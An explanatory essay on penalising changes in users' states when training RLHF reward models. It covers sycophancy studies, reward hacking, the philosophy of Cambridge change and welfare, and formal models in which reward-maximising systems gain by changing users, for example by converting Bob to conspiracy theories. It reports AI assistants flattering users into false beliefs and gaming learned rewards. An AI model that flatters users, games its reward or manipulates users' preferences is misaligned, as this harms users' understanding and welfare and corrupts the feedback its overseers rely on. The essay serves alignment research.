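# Penalising changes in user states when training reward models from human preferences

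## How preference-trained reward models work and where a penalty can enter

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human judgement, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a separate model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant until its replies earn high scores. The reward model scores the text of a reply, but a reply can also change the person who reads it, by correcting or hardening a belief, teaching a skill, or calming them down. A change penalty is one proposed remedy for assistants that win approval while changing people for the worse. It reduces the reward in proportion to how far the user's state has moved from some baseline.

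In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students use two chatbots they had built, in turn, to debug two machine-learning programs with four planted errors each. When a student guessed wrongly about a problem, one chatbot agreed ("Absolutely, your insight is well-founded") and the other corrected the student ("Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions"). With the agreeing chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice, and finished with significantly worse programs. They still rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

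In that experiment, agreeing only kept the chatbot's rating from falling. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports higher ratings for sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that the facts do not warrant. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to use it again, but became less willing to repair the conflict.

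However, people can approve of a reply more without being harmed more by it, so a penalty needs some measure of harm besides the rating. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy or revise emails with it. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 0.78 points lower on respect than the default version and 0.64 lower on satisfaction. Yet participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and their finished emails were of similar quality. Short, easy tasks may have hidden a difference.

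### From preference pairs to a trained assistant

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt and a label showing which one a judge preferred. Developers collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. The label is relative, so both replies may be wrong, including the "chosen" one. Some interfaces let judges say how strongly they prefer a reply, but developers usually reduce this to a binary label before training.

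The reward model turns these bits into scores by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. The model's predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted probability that a judge chooses A is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' labels as probable as possible. The usual loss for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. If 73 of 100 judges choose A, the gap settles at about 1.0.

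A preference-trained reward model predicts which of two replies a person will prefer from the difference between the replies' scores. Adding ten points to every reply to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so a penalty that is the same for every reply has no effect either. The penalty can only work where replies differ in their effect on the user.

Many factors can influence a reward model's single score. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the interface. If judges choose a reply because it is warm, and warm replies also tend to agree with the user, the model can learn to reward agreement as well as warmth.

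In the last stage the developer trains the policy, meaning the assistant itself, to earn a high score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

maximise (average r) − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from that of the base model, the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(βr), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives our two replies equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β = 3, it does so 95% of the time, a much stronger preference than the judges had.

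Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's false belief above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they kept only the best-scoring of several sampled replies, agreement rose on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and fell on the rest. Whether training on a learned score pushes towards flattery therefore depends on which kind of reply already scores higher.

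Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute, and the proxy used in its place. This gap may do little harm at first, but a lot once training pushes the policy towards unusual replies that the reward model's data hardly covered.

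*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages users would mark with a "love" reaction, which they often leave as a conversation closes. Under the strongest optimisation, the share of the assistant's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. This hack exploited a coincidence in the data and didn't require any change in the users. The flattering reply to the student can earn its score in a more troubling way, by leaving her sure of something false.

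### The judge and the user

The user state is the set of facts about a user that an interaction can alter: beliefs, preferences, mood, skills, health, money and relationships. The user record is stored text or data about the user, such as a profile, a memory file or a click history. Either can change without the other. Deleting a click history does not change the user's tastes, and a chatbot may talk someone into a false belief without any file recording it. A penalty computed from the record can therefore miss real changes in the user. It can also count description-only changes, which alter how the record describes a user without altering the user.

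The judge, who gives the label, can be the user, a paid annotator or another model. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, though products also collect comparisons from people in everyday use. A paid annotator who reads the exchange about the faulty program can include in her label a guess about how a reply would affect the student, but picking the flattering reply does not make her own work or her own understanding of the subject worse.

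Having someone other than the user judge the replies has an advantage. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked crowd-workers to compare replies to people who had stated a misconception. They expected the labels to be more reliable because the worker "is not the user who believes the misconception". The workers tended to prefer a correction with an explanation to a persuasive endorsement of the misconception, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

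The same experiment also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. Across 266 misconceptions, the model scored a response endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The endorsement usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. These tests were hard because the experimenters had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

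*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a physical example of this problem. A robotic hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from annotators who watched flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because this looked like grasping on the screen. Annotators who read a conversation are similarly limited because they cannot see the student's later understanding.

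When users rate the replies they receive, the labels come from the people whose states may change. But a user gives her label after reading the reply, and if it has persuaded her, she judges it by the belief it gave her. She may also be rating something other than the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of people chose the sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. After such conversations, people expected to need more effort to feel understood by those closest to them. A thumbs-up would either not record this change in user state or record it as a success.

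Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from the prompt's own author yield more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent judges, since an author who holds a misconception will favour the reply that shares it. They did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, who graded replies in three public datasets for how far they agreed with the user. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the less agreeable from the share in which it was the more agreeable:

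| Dataset | Who judged | Margin, all pairs | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowd-workers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column fits the conjecture, but the overall margins do not. The datasets differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their judges, so the comparison cannot confirm or refute the conjecture. It does suggest that any general preference for flattery is weaker than usually claimed. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

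Replacing one kind of judge with another therefore changes the errors in the labels, but the labels still do not measure the user's state. A change penalty adds such a measurement, or an estimate of one.

### Where a penalty can enter

A developer can apply the penalty in the labels, in the reward model's own training loss, or in the reward that the policy earns.

A penalty can enter through the labels, either by asking judges which reply leaves the user better informed or by changing the mix of pairs they have already labelled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing the data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that agreement is not preferred where the user needed correcting. The rest of the pipeline can stay as it is, but each label carries only one bit, so how much a reply changed someone can be captured only through how often judges choose it. To turn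 a reward gap of 1.0 in favour of the flattering reply into a gap of 0.25 against it, the rate at which judges choose that reply would have to fall from 73% to 44%.

A penalty can also be added to the training loss. Casper and colleagues write the reward model's loss as an error term plus a regulariser, an extra term that discourages some kinds of solution. A developer can use the regulariser to raise the loss whenever replies that change users a great deal receive high scores. The reward model then follows the labels less closely, but only in those cases. Nobody has to estimate the user's state again once the reward model is trained, but its score can reflect only those effects on the user that can be inferred from the prompt and reply.

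The most direct method leaves the reward model alone and subtracts the penalty while the policy trains:

R = r − λ × d.

Here r is the learned score, d is the distance between the user state and a baseline (such as the user's starting state), and λ is the number of reward points subtracted per unit of change. The KL term in the standard objective looks similar, but it restrains change in the assistant rather than in the user. A developer can adjust λ without retraining the reward model. But training the policy requires a value of d for every reply it generates, and real users never read most of those replies, so the value has to come from a simulated user or another model's estimate.

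Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of the same form, r − λA, where A is 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. They prove that the right λ yields the policy closest to the unpenalised one among those that agree no more often than the base model did. If one endorsement scores 2.0 and one correction scores 1.0, the right λ is 1.0, the difference between the two scores. Because A is a property of the reply and d is a property of the person, an endorsement that the student ignores has A = 1 but d = 0. Shapira and colleagues also warn that any practical detector of agreement makes mistakes that training against it may exploit. An estimate of d is open to the same kind of reward hacking.

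An invented example shows the arithmetic of R = r − λ × d, with λ = 0.5. After the student's wrong guess, the assistant could flatter her, give a plain one-line answer, or teach her a lesson on the subject. The last two columns give each reply's share in the trained policy when β = 1 and the base model produces all three equally often.

| Reply | r | d | R | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
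|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.0 | 3 | 0.5 | 46% | 36% |
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 17% | 46% |
| Good lesson | 1.8 | 4 | −0.2 | 37% | 18% |

In the first two rows, the penalty has the effect its designer wanted, and the plain reply now beats the flattering one. But it also halves the share of the lesson, the best thing the assistant could have offered her, because learning something properly is a large change in her state.

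A smaller λ does not help. The plain reply outscores the lesson once λ passes about 0.23 but outscores the flattery only once λ passes 0.4, so any penalty large enough to rank the flattery below the plain reply also ranks the lesson below it. No positive λ can rank the lesson above the flattery, because the lesson starts with a slightly lower score and changes the student more. The problem is that d measures how much the student changes but not whether the change benefits her.

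## Which changes in a user's situation are real and which matter to welfare

The penalty in R = r − λ × d assumes that someone can tell how far a user's state has moved. This is hard because many things can become true of a person without the person changing. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for help with her household budget. While she reads the reply, her landlord decides to raise the rent, her bank reclassifies her as a low-risk customer, and she learns what compound interest is. All three events make something new true of her, but only learning about compound interest changes her own state.

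### Cambridge change and intrinsic properties

Last year Mary was taller than her son John. John has since grown six inches, so Mary is now shorter than he is, though her own height is the same. In the late 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change. The name alludes to the Cambridge philosophers Bertrand Russell and J. M. E. McTaggart, who said a thing changes when contradictory attributes hold of it at different times. By that definition Mary has changed. *'Cambridge' changes* (Paul, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Geach accepts that every real change is also a Cambridge change, but denies that every Cambridge change is real. He wrote that butter does not change by rising in price, and that Herbert does not change by becoming an object of envy to Edith. Geach admitted that the sense of "change" he had in mind was "hard to explicate".

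The stock example is Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died, wherever she was and whether or not she had heard. In *Noncausal connections* (1974), Jaegwon Kim held that her widowhood depended on his death without being an effect of it. According to Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008), Paul Helm replied in 1975 that a merely Cambridge event is no event at all and so cannot depend on anything. Whoever is right, a widow's income and legal standing may depend on her husband's death, so a change can be merely Cambridge and still matter a great deal to the person.

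Philosophers usually draw Geach's line using intrinsic properties, which a thing has purely because of how it is in itself. Extrinsic properties depend on its relation to the rest of the world. Mass is intrinsic and weight is extrinsic, since the same body weighs less on the Moon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), there is something of a consensus that an object really changes in an event if and only if it had some intrinsic property before the event that it lacks afterwards. By this test, the lesson on compound interest changes the woman, but the landlord's decision does not change her until she hears of it.

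The distinction has proved easier to use than to define. A relational property can also be intrinsic, though many writers treat the two as opposites. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a relational property that a person has regardless of anything outside her. Similarly, a user's fearing debt more than boredom is a relation between two of her own attitudes. A designer therefore can't find the merely Cambridge changes by searching a user record for comparisons.

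Under a definition usually credited to Kim, a property is intrinsic if and only if an object could have it while alone in the universe. This correctly counts worry as intrinsic, since a solitary person could feel it, and excludes owing rent, which requires a landlord. David Lewis objected that being alone meets this definition but isn't intrinsic. A stricter version requires that both solitary and accompanied objects can have the property, and that both can lack it. Rae Langton and Lewis found that this version fails too, because the contrived property of being either a solitary cube or an accompanied non-cube meets all the conditions. Later work by Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons rules out any definition built only from logic, possibility, parthood and sets, given standard assumptions about what is possible.

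Lewis's informal explanations of "intrinsic" are circular, since each relies on a prior idea of how a thing is in itself. They also conflict in some cases. A perfect duplicate of Barack Obama would not be Obama, so being Obama is not intrinsic if duplicates must share all their intrinsic properties. Yet nothing outside Obama seems to make him Obama, which suggests that the property is intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophical uses of the distinction do not depend on its exact analysis. Nobody needs one to see that a rent rise changes a user's circumstances, while learning a lesson changes the user. But a developer who wants a program to sort thousands of stored facts about users has no purely logical test to give it.

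The user state also includes both intrinsic and non-intrinsic properties. Moods and skills are plausibly intrinsic, but money and relationships are not, because a bank balance is a claim on a bank and a friendship depends on another person. Philosophers disagree about beliefs. Individualists hold that a thinker's intrinsic properties fix what she believes, a view Tyler Burge attacked. Even if the individualists are right, the truth of a belief depends on the world. When the landlord raises the woman's rent, her belief that it is £900 becomes false even though nothing in her mind has changed.

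A penalty that counted only intrinsic changes would therefore leave out money and friendship. Some philosophers also think Geach dismissed too much. Weberman, in *Cambridge changes revisited*, argues that some relational changes are genuine for things we identify by properties that can't be reduced to physical ones, such as social phenomena, historical events and artworks. A marriage or a household is arguably such a social phenomenon, even if the people in it are not.

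### Three meanings of "only the description changed"

People who dismiss a change by saying that only the description changed may mean that a relation changed because something else did. For example, a woman becomes the assistant's ten-millionth user, or becomes the poorest tenant on her street when a poorer one moves out. In these cases, called mere Cambridge changes, an old description of her becomes false and a new one becomes true entirely because of something outside her.

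An apparent change in a user's situation may also be only the same facts put into different words. Suppose a user tells the assistant that she saves £100 a month, and the assistant replies that she saves £1,200 a year. Both statements were true before the conversation and remain true after it, so no fact about her savings has changed. If the larger figure encourages her to save more, her motivation has changed, and a penalty or reward should respond to that change.

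A change in the user's state may also mean that a program edited the user's record. Suppose the assistant's memory file described the user as a cautious spender and now describes her as an impulsive one. The edit doesn't change her at that moment, but unlike the rewording, it is a real change to a database and can affect her later. When she next asks about a loan, the assistant may read the entry and lecture her about self-control. If the program deletes a note that she supports her mother, next month's budget may leave no money for that support.

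If a designer computes d from the file, the assistant will be penalised for correcting a spelling mistake in the woman's profile. But a designer who looks only at the woman at the end of the conversation will miss the budget that leaves out her mother.

### Why nobody can count "any change"

A designer can't avoid these distinctions by penalising every change, because each reply makes countless new things true of the user. After reading a reply that mentions overdrafts, for example, the woman has seen the word "overdraft" between one and 100 times since lunch, between one and 101 times, and so on.

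On what philosophers call the "abundant" conception of properties, there is a property for every way of classifying things, however arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, it follows that everything always changes and that any two objects are exactly as similar as any other two. Lewis believed in abundant properties but thought them useless for measuring resemblance, because "too much structure is no better than none" for drawing distinctions.

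Satosi Watanabe gave an exact version of the problem, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If similarity depends on the number of shared predicates, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Blumson stresses in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that the theorem does not need infinitely many predicates, as a small case shows. Suppose the only facts about the woman are whether she has a written budget and whether she is worried. She can then be in four possible states. A predicate such as "worried or without a budget" picks out a set of these states, and four states form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so there are 16 predicates. Any two different states disagree on exactly half of them.

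If the assistant gives her a budget and she stays worried, 8 of the 16 predicates change truth value. If she gains a budget and also stops worrying, 8 still change. A penalty that counts every changed predicate is therefore the same for every reply that changes her at all. Any reply she reads will change her in some way, so the penalty is the same for all of them and has no effect on training.

A working system would use a short list of features instead, so the penalty would depend on which features are listed. Suppose a good explanation has a learned score of 1.8 and leads the woman to start saving £100 a month, while a plain reply scores 1.0 and changes nothing on the list. Each listed feature that changes adds 1 to d, and λ is 0.5.

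| How the list describes her saving | d for the explanation | R for the explanation | R for the plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "saves £100 a month" | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| "saves £100 a month", "saves £1,200 a year", "spends £100 a month less than she earns" | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Training favours the explanation when the list includes the fact once, but favours the plain reply when the list includes the same fact under three names, even though the woman and her savings are no different. Blumson treats predicates that entail each other as one, so being triangular and being trilateral count as a single similarity between two shapes. This would fix the list here, but it would help less with a real user record, where a customer's spending and a risk score partly derived from it overlap without either entailing the other.

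Deleting duplicates does not remove the dependence on vocabulary. In the 1970s David Miller showed this for measures of how close a false theory comes to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness works through his example, which is about hot, rainy and windy weather. The same construction applies to users. Suppose the woman starts out worried, tired and confused. We can call her "level" if she is both worried and tired, or neither, and "square" if she is both worried and confused, or neither. At the start she is also level and square. Knowing whether she is worried, level and square is enough to work out whether she is tired and whether she is confused, so each vocabulary can express everything the other can.

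| What the reply does | Changes counted as worried, tired, confused | Changes counted as worried, level, square |
|---|---|---|
| Ends her worry only | 1 | 3 |
| Ends her worry, tiredness and confusion | 3 | 1 |

When she stops worrying but stays tired and confused, she is no longer level or square, so all three items in the invented vocabulary change. If all three troubles end together, she remains level and square, and only one item changes. Ranking the replies by number of changes therefore gives opposite orders in the two vocabularies. Restricting the list to intrinsic properties wouldn't help, since all five words describe the woman alone. "Level" also isn't logically more complicated than "tired", because someone who began with the invented words could define "tired" as being either both worried and level or neither.

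A natural reply is that "tired" marks a real division among people and "level" is a contrivance, because tiredness slows people down while being level seems to explain nothing. This reply requires a way to find out which properties are real, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their role in causal relations might be the evidence. Another reply is that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. The woman who has merely stopped worrying is one step from where she began in one vocabulary and three steps away in the other, so the two descriptions cannot be of the same state. This reply avoids the contradiction, but two designers with different vocabularies still cannot settle whose distances are right.

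Using a rule to exclude some kinds of properties can also go wrong. David Armstrong's theory admits conjunctive properties but no negative or disjunctive ones. Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other. He proposes to keep counting shared properties but to weight each by how natural or important it is.

A designer can adopt this proposal's treatment of importance without deciding which properties are natural. She can give "worried" a large weight, "level" no weight, and three names for the same saving habit one shared weight. (Some penalties from research on side effects, described later, avoid a list of weighted properties.) But her weights can only be as good as her view of what makes a user's life go better or worse.

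### Harms that a person never learns of

Description-only changes should not all get a weight of zero. Zero works for Mary's height and the yearly savings figure, but it fails for some changes that happen entirely outside the person.

Philosophers often test theories of welfare with the example of a deceived businessman. He dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business has done well. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his neighbours only pretended to respect him, and his partner had been stealing from the company. None of this affected his experience. If the neighbours had changed their minds about him halfway through his life, that would have been a mere Cambridge change in him, like Edith's envy of Herbert.

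Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that people whose friends betray them, or whom others treat politely but ridicule behind their backs, suffer a misfortune even if they never find out. On his view, discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad. He concludes that some goods and evils are irreducibly relational, meaning that they consist in relations between a person and circumstances that may lie outside the person's body, mind and even lifetime.

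Theories of welfare differ on such cases. On a mental-state theory, only what goes on in someone's mind makes their life better or worse for them, so the businessman did as well as a man with the same experiences and a faithful wife, and the ridiculed person loses nothing. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes desire theory as the view that people fare well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they know it. The businessman wanted his family to love him, and a false belief that they did could not fulfil that desire. Most people also want their friends to be loyal, so a desire theory counts Nagel's betrayals as harms. On objective-list theories, certain things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them, commonly including friendship, knowledge and achievement. The businessman had less of each than he thought, and the person with disloyal friends lacks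 real friendship.

Desire theories need some limit on which desires count towards welfare. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and hoping for his recovery. The two never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowledge. If the fulfilment of any desire improves a life, this cure improved Parfit's life, which he finds implausible. A narrower version, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It excludes the stranger's cure, but still counts an undetected deception as bad for someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. A designer who adopted this limit would ignore a user's hopes about strangers when assessing her welfare, but would count her wish for the truth about her own finances.

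Some philosophers would still accept the rule about description-only changes. In *The Limits of Well-Being*, Shelly Kagan argues that a benefit must make an intrinsic difference in the person: "Otherwise there would be nothing in it for him." On this view, a person is only a body and a mind, but a person's life includes much else. *Me and My Life* (Kagan 1994) develops the resulting distinction between being well-off and having a life that goes well. By that distinction, the businessman could have been well-off while his life went badly.

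Philosophy Etc's *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005) quotes Kagan's argument but doubts that it matters much, because someone who accepted it could keep promoting the same things and just stop calling some of them welfare. A later note to the post adds that the argument equivocates between different senses of "affecting" a person. Kagan himself allows that if welfare is limited to what lies within the person, other personal goods may often be more important. For penalties, a welfare-relevant change is one that makes the user's life go better or worse, so it includes changes that Kagan would place in the life rather than in the person.

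The theories disagree less about what an assistant should do than these examples suggest, because users eventually discover most hidden harms. If the assistant sends the woman's rent to the wrong account, her landlord will eventually contact her. A mental-state theorist who sees no harm in the missing payment itself will still want to penalise it for the distress it will cause. The theories still disagree about harms she never discovers. Suppose the assistant forwards her figures to her brother, who thinks less of her from then on but is as friendly as before. If this has no further consequences, a designer who penalises it sides against mental-state theories.

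Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whose brain damage leaves him like a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies his few remaining desires. The man has changed enormously and does not mind, so a measure of satisfaction might miss the injury, though no rule about description-only changes would. Nagel thinks we can see the misfortune only by comparing the man with the person he was and the person he could be now. If only present desires matter, nothing is wrong, and if only pleasure matters, he has lost something only if he now has less pleasure than he would otherwise have had. A user who no longer wants to understand her own finances, and is happy to let an assistant manage them, is in a far milder position, but her satisfaction is similarly poor evidence of whether the change was good for her.

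### Four kinds of change in one budget conversation

Whether something changes in the user is therefore a separate question from whether it matters to her welfare. The table gives an example of each combination from the conversation about the household budget. "Change in her" means an intrinsic change, such as a new belief, skill or mood, by the time the conversation ends.

| | Welfare-relevant | Not welfare-relevant |
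|---|---|---|
| **Change in her** | She learns to plan for irregular bills and stops dreading them. Or she comes away wrongly convinced that she can afford a new car. | She remembers that the assistant listed rent before food. |
| **No change in her** | The assistant sets up her rent payment to the wrong account, and she doesn't notice. | The assistant moves her coffee from "food" to "leisure" in the budget file, and the totals stay the same. |

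A penalty on all changes in the woman would treat the new skill and the false belief about the car alike, and would slightly penalise her memory of the list. Neither this penalty nor her own rating at the end of the conversation would register the rent payment. A penalty computed from the budget file might register it, but could also count the move of the coffee, which does her no harm. A later section discusses training pairs built from such examples, which could teach a reward model to respond to the columns of the table instead of the rows.

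Both examples in the bottom row can change over time. The wrong payment will lead to a letter about arrears, and then she will be worried as well as in debt. The coffee entry is harmless for now, but if the assistant later advises her to halve her spending on leisure, the new category could lead her to give up something she enjoys.

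## Formal models of when a learned reward encourages changing the user

A developer who knows which changes in a user are harmful still has to find out whether training will push an assistant to cause them. Some researchers study this with mathematical models small enough to solve exactly. They specify how a system's actions change a person and how that person rates the actions, then work out which behaviour earns the most reward.

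Formal models usually start from the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an agent acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. An MDP has one fixed reward function, so it cannot describe a person who comes to like what she used to dislike.

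### A decision process in which the evaluator changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the evaluator change as well. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person's mind;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
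- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would give this step if her cognitive state were θ.

R_θ also applies to steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state, much as a sober person can say what his friends should do if he gets drunk.

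In the main example, a system can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary outlook. Bob rates the two actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Suppose the system's reward at each step is the rating Bob gives that step at the time. Recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective. The first conspiracy theory gets a reward of −100, because ordinary Bob rates it, and every later one gets 100. Over H steps, the system receives −100 + 100(H − 1) for converting Bob and 10H for leaving him alone.

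| Horizon H | Leave Bob alone | Convert him and keep going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob pays from a horizon of three steps onwards, although he objects strongly when it happens.

To say that a system changed Bob, one needs an account of what he would have been like without it. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … that results if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. In Bob's case, there is an incentive at a horizon of three but not at two. This definition is demanding, because an objective creates no influence incentive if even one of its optimal policies leaves Bob as he would have been, whether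 or not training would find that policy.

One could object that if conversion is so bad for Bob, he should rate the first step far below the example's −100, and lower still when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding up their ratings also assumes that a point represents the same amount of value to both.

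In another of their examples, the result depends on that assumption. A person in her usual state gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to further influence. She prefers inaction by five points in either state. Yet over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing her and then doing nothing earns 25, because she scores both options 20 points higher once influenced. A developer who adds up a reward model's scores over a conversation has the same problem, because preference labels don't determine how scores given before the user changed compare with scores given afterwards.

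### Why changing the horizon does not remove the incentive

Since converting Bob doesn't pay within two steps, a short horizon might look like a remedy. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first. One particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her to the second, and nothing moves her back. There are finitely many states and actions, and no chance is involved. Write r̄ for the long-run average reward per step, with each step rated by the person as she is at that step. If some policy π satisfies

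r̄(π, after influence) − max r̄(π′, without influence) > ε, for some ε > 0,

where π′ ranges over all policies that never influence her, then at every sufficiently long horizon all optimal policies influence her.

The proof works because influencing the person causes only a limited initial loss of reward. The system may have to spend several steps reaching the right situation and may get poor ratings on the way, but this happens once, while the gain of more than ε per step keeps adding up. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing restores his old outlook, but the same arithmetic applies, since getting 100 points a step instead of 10 eventually makes up for any initial loss.

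The theorem doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is, and nobody has shown that real users meet its condition. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy mathematics could satisfy the condition just as well as a system that turns users into conspiracy theorists.

A short horizon limits influence because the system cannot carry out or discover any plan that takes more steps than the horizon allows, and it has less time to make up the reward it loses while carrying out shorter plans. But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in later recommendations, so a recommender with a one-step horizon will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might make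 it worthwhile for the system to instil near-addictive habits in users, which a one-step system couldn't plan for.

As the horizon lengthens, the same kind of influence can even become more rewarding than inaction and then less rewarding again. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influencing the person earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Over 5 steps, influence earns 4 points in total and inaction earns 5. Over 6 steps, influence earns 10 and inaction 6. Influence continues to earn more until the horizon reaches 16 steps, when it earns 15 and inaction 16. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, which lengthening it again to 20 would remove.

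It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developer keeps retraining it on new data. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted. An assistant trained on single replies could acquire a longer horizon in the same way if its developer scored each reply by whether the user came back the next week.

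### Eight choices of whose evaluation counts

If no horizon is safe, a designer could change which version of the person does the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, using Bob and several other invented people. One of these people, Derek, is adapted from Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10.

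The last two columns show whether an optimal system changes each man, assuming Bob starts with his ordinary outlook and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | It can pay to turn people into more generous raters | Changed | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Earlier objections count for nothing | Changed | Changed |
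| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Early opinions become locked in, and the person may change anyway | Left alone | Changed |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people improve on that | Left alone | Changed |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter the natural evolution | Often only inaction is allowed | Left alone | Left alone |
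| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait and flattery still pay, and the system can do less | Left alone | Changed |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach, each with a veto | Often only inaction is allowed | Left alone | Left alone |

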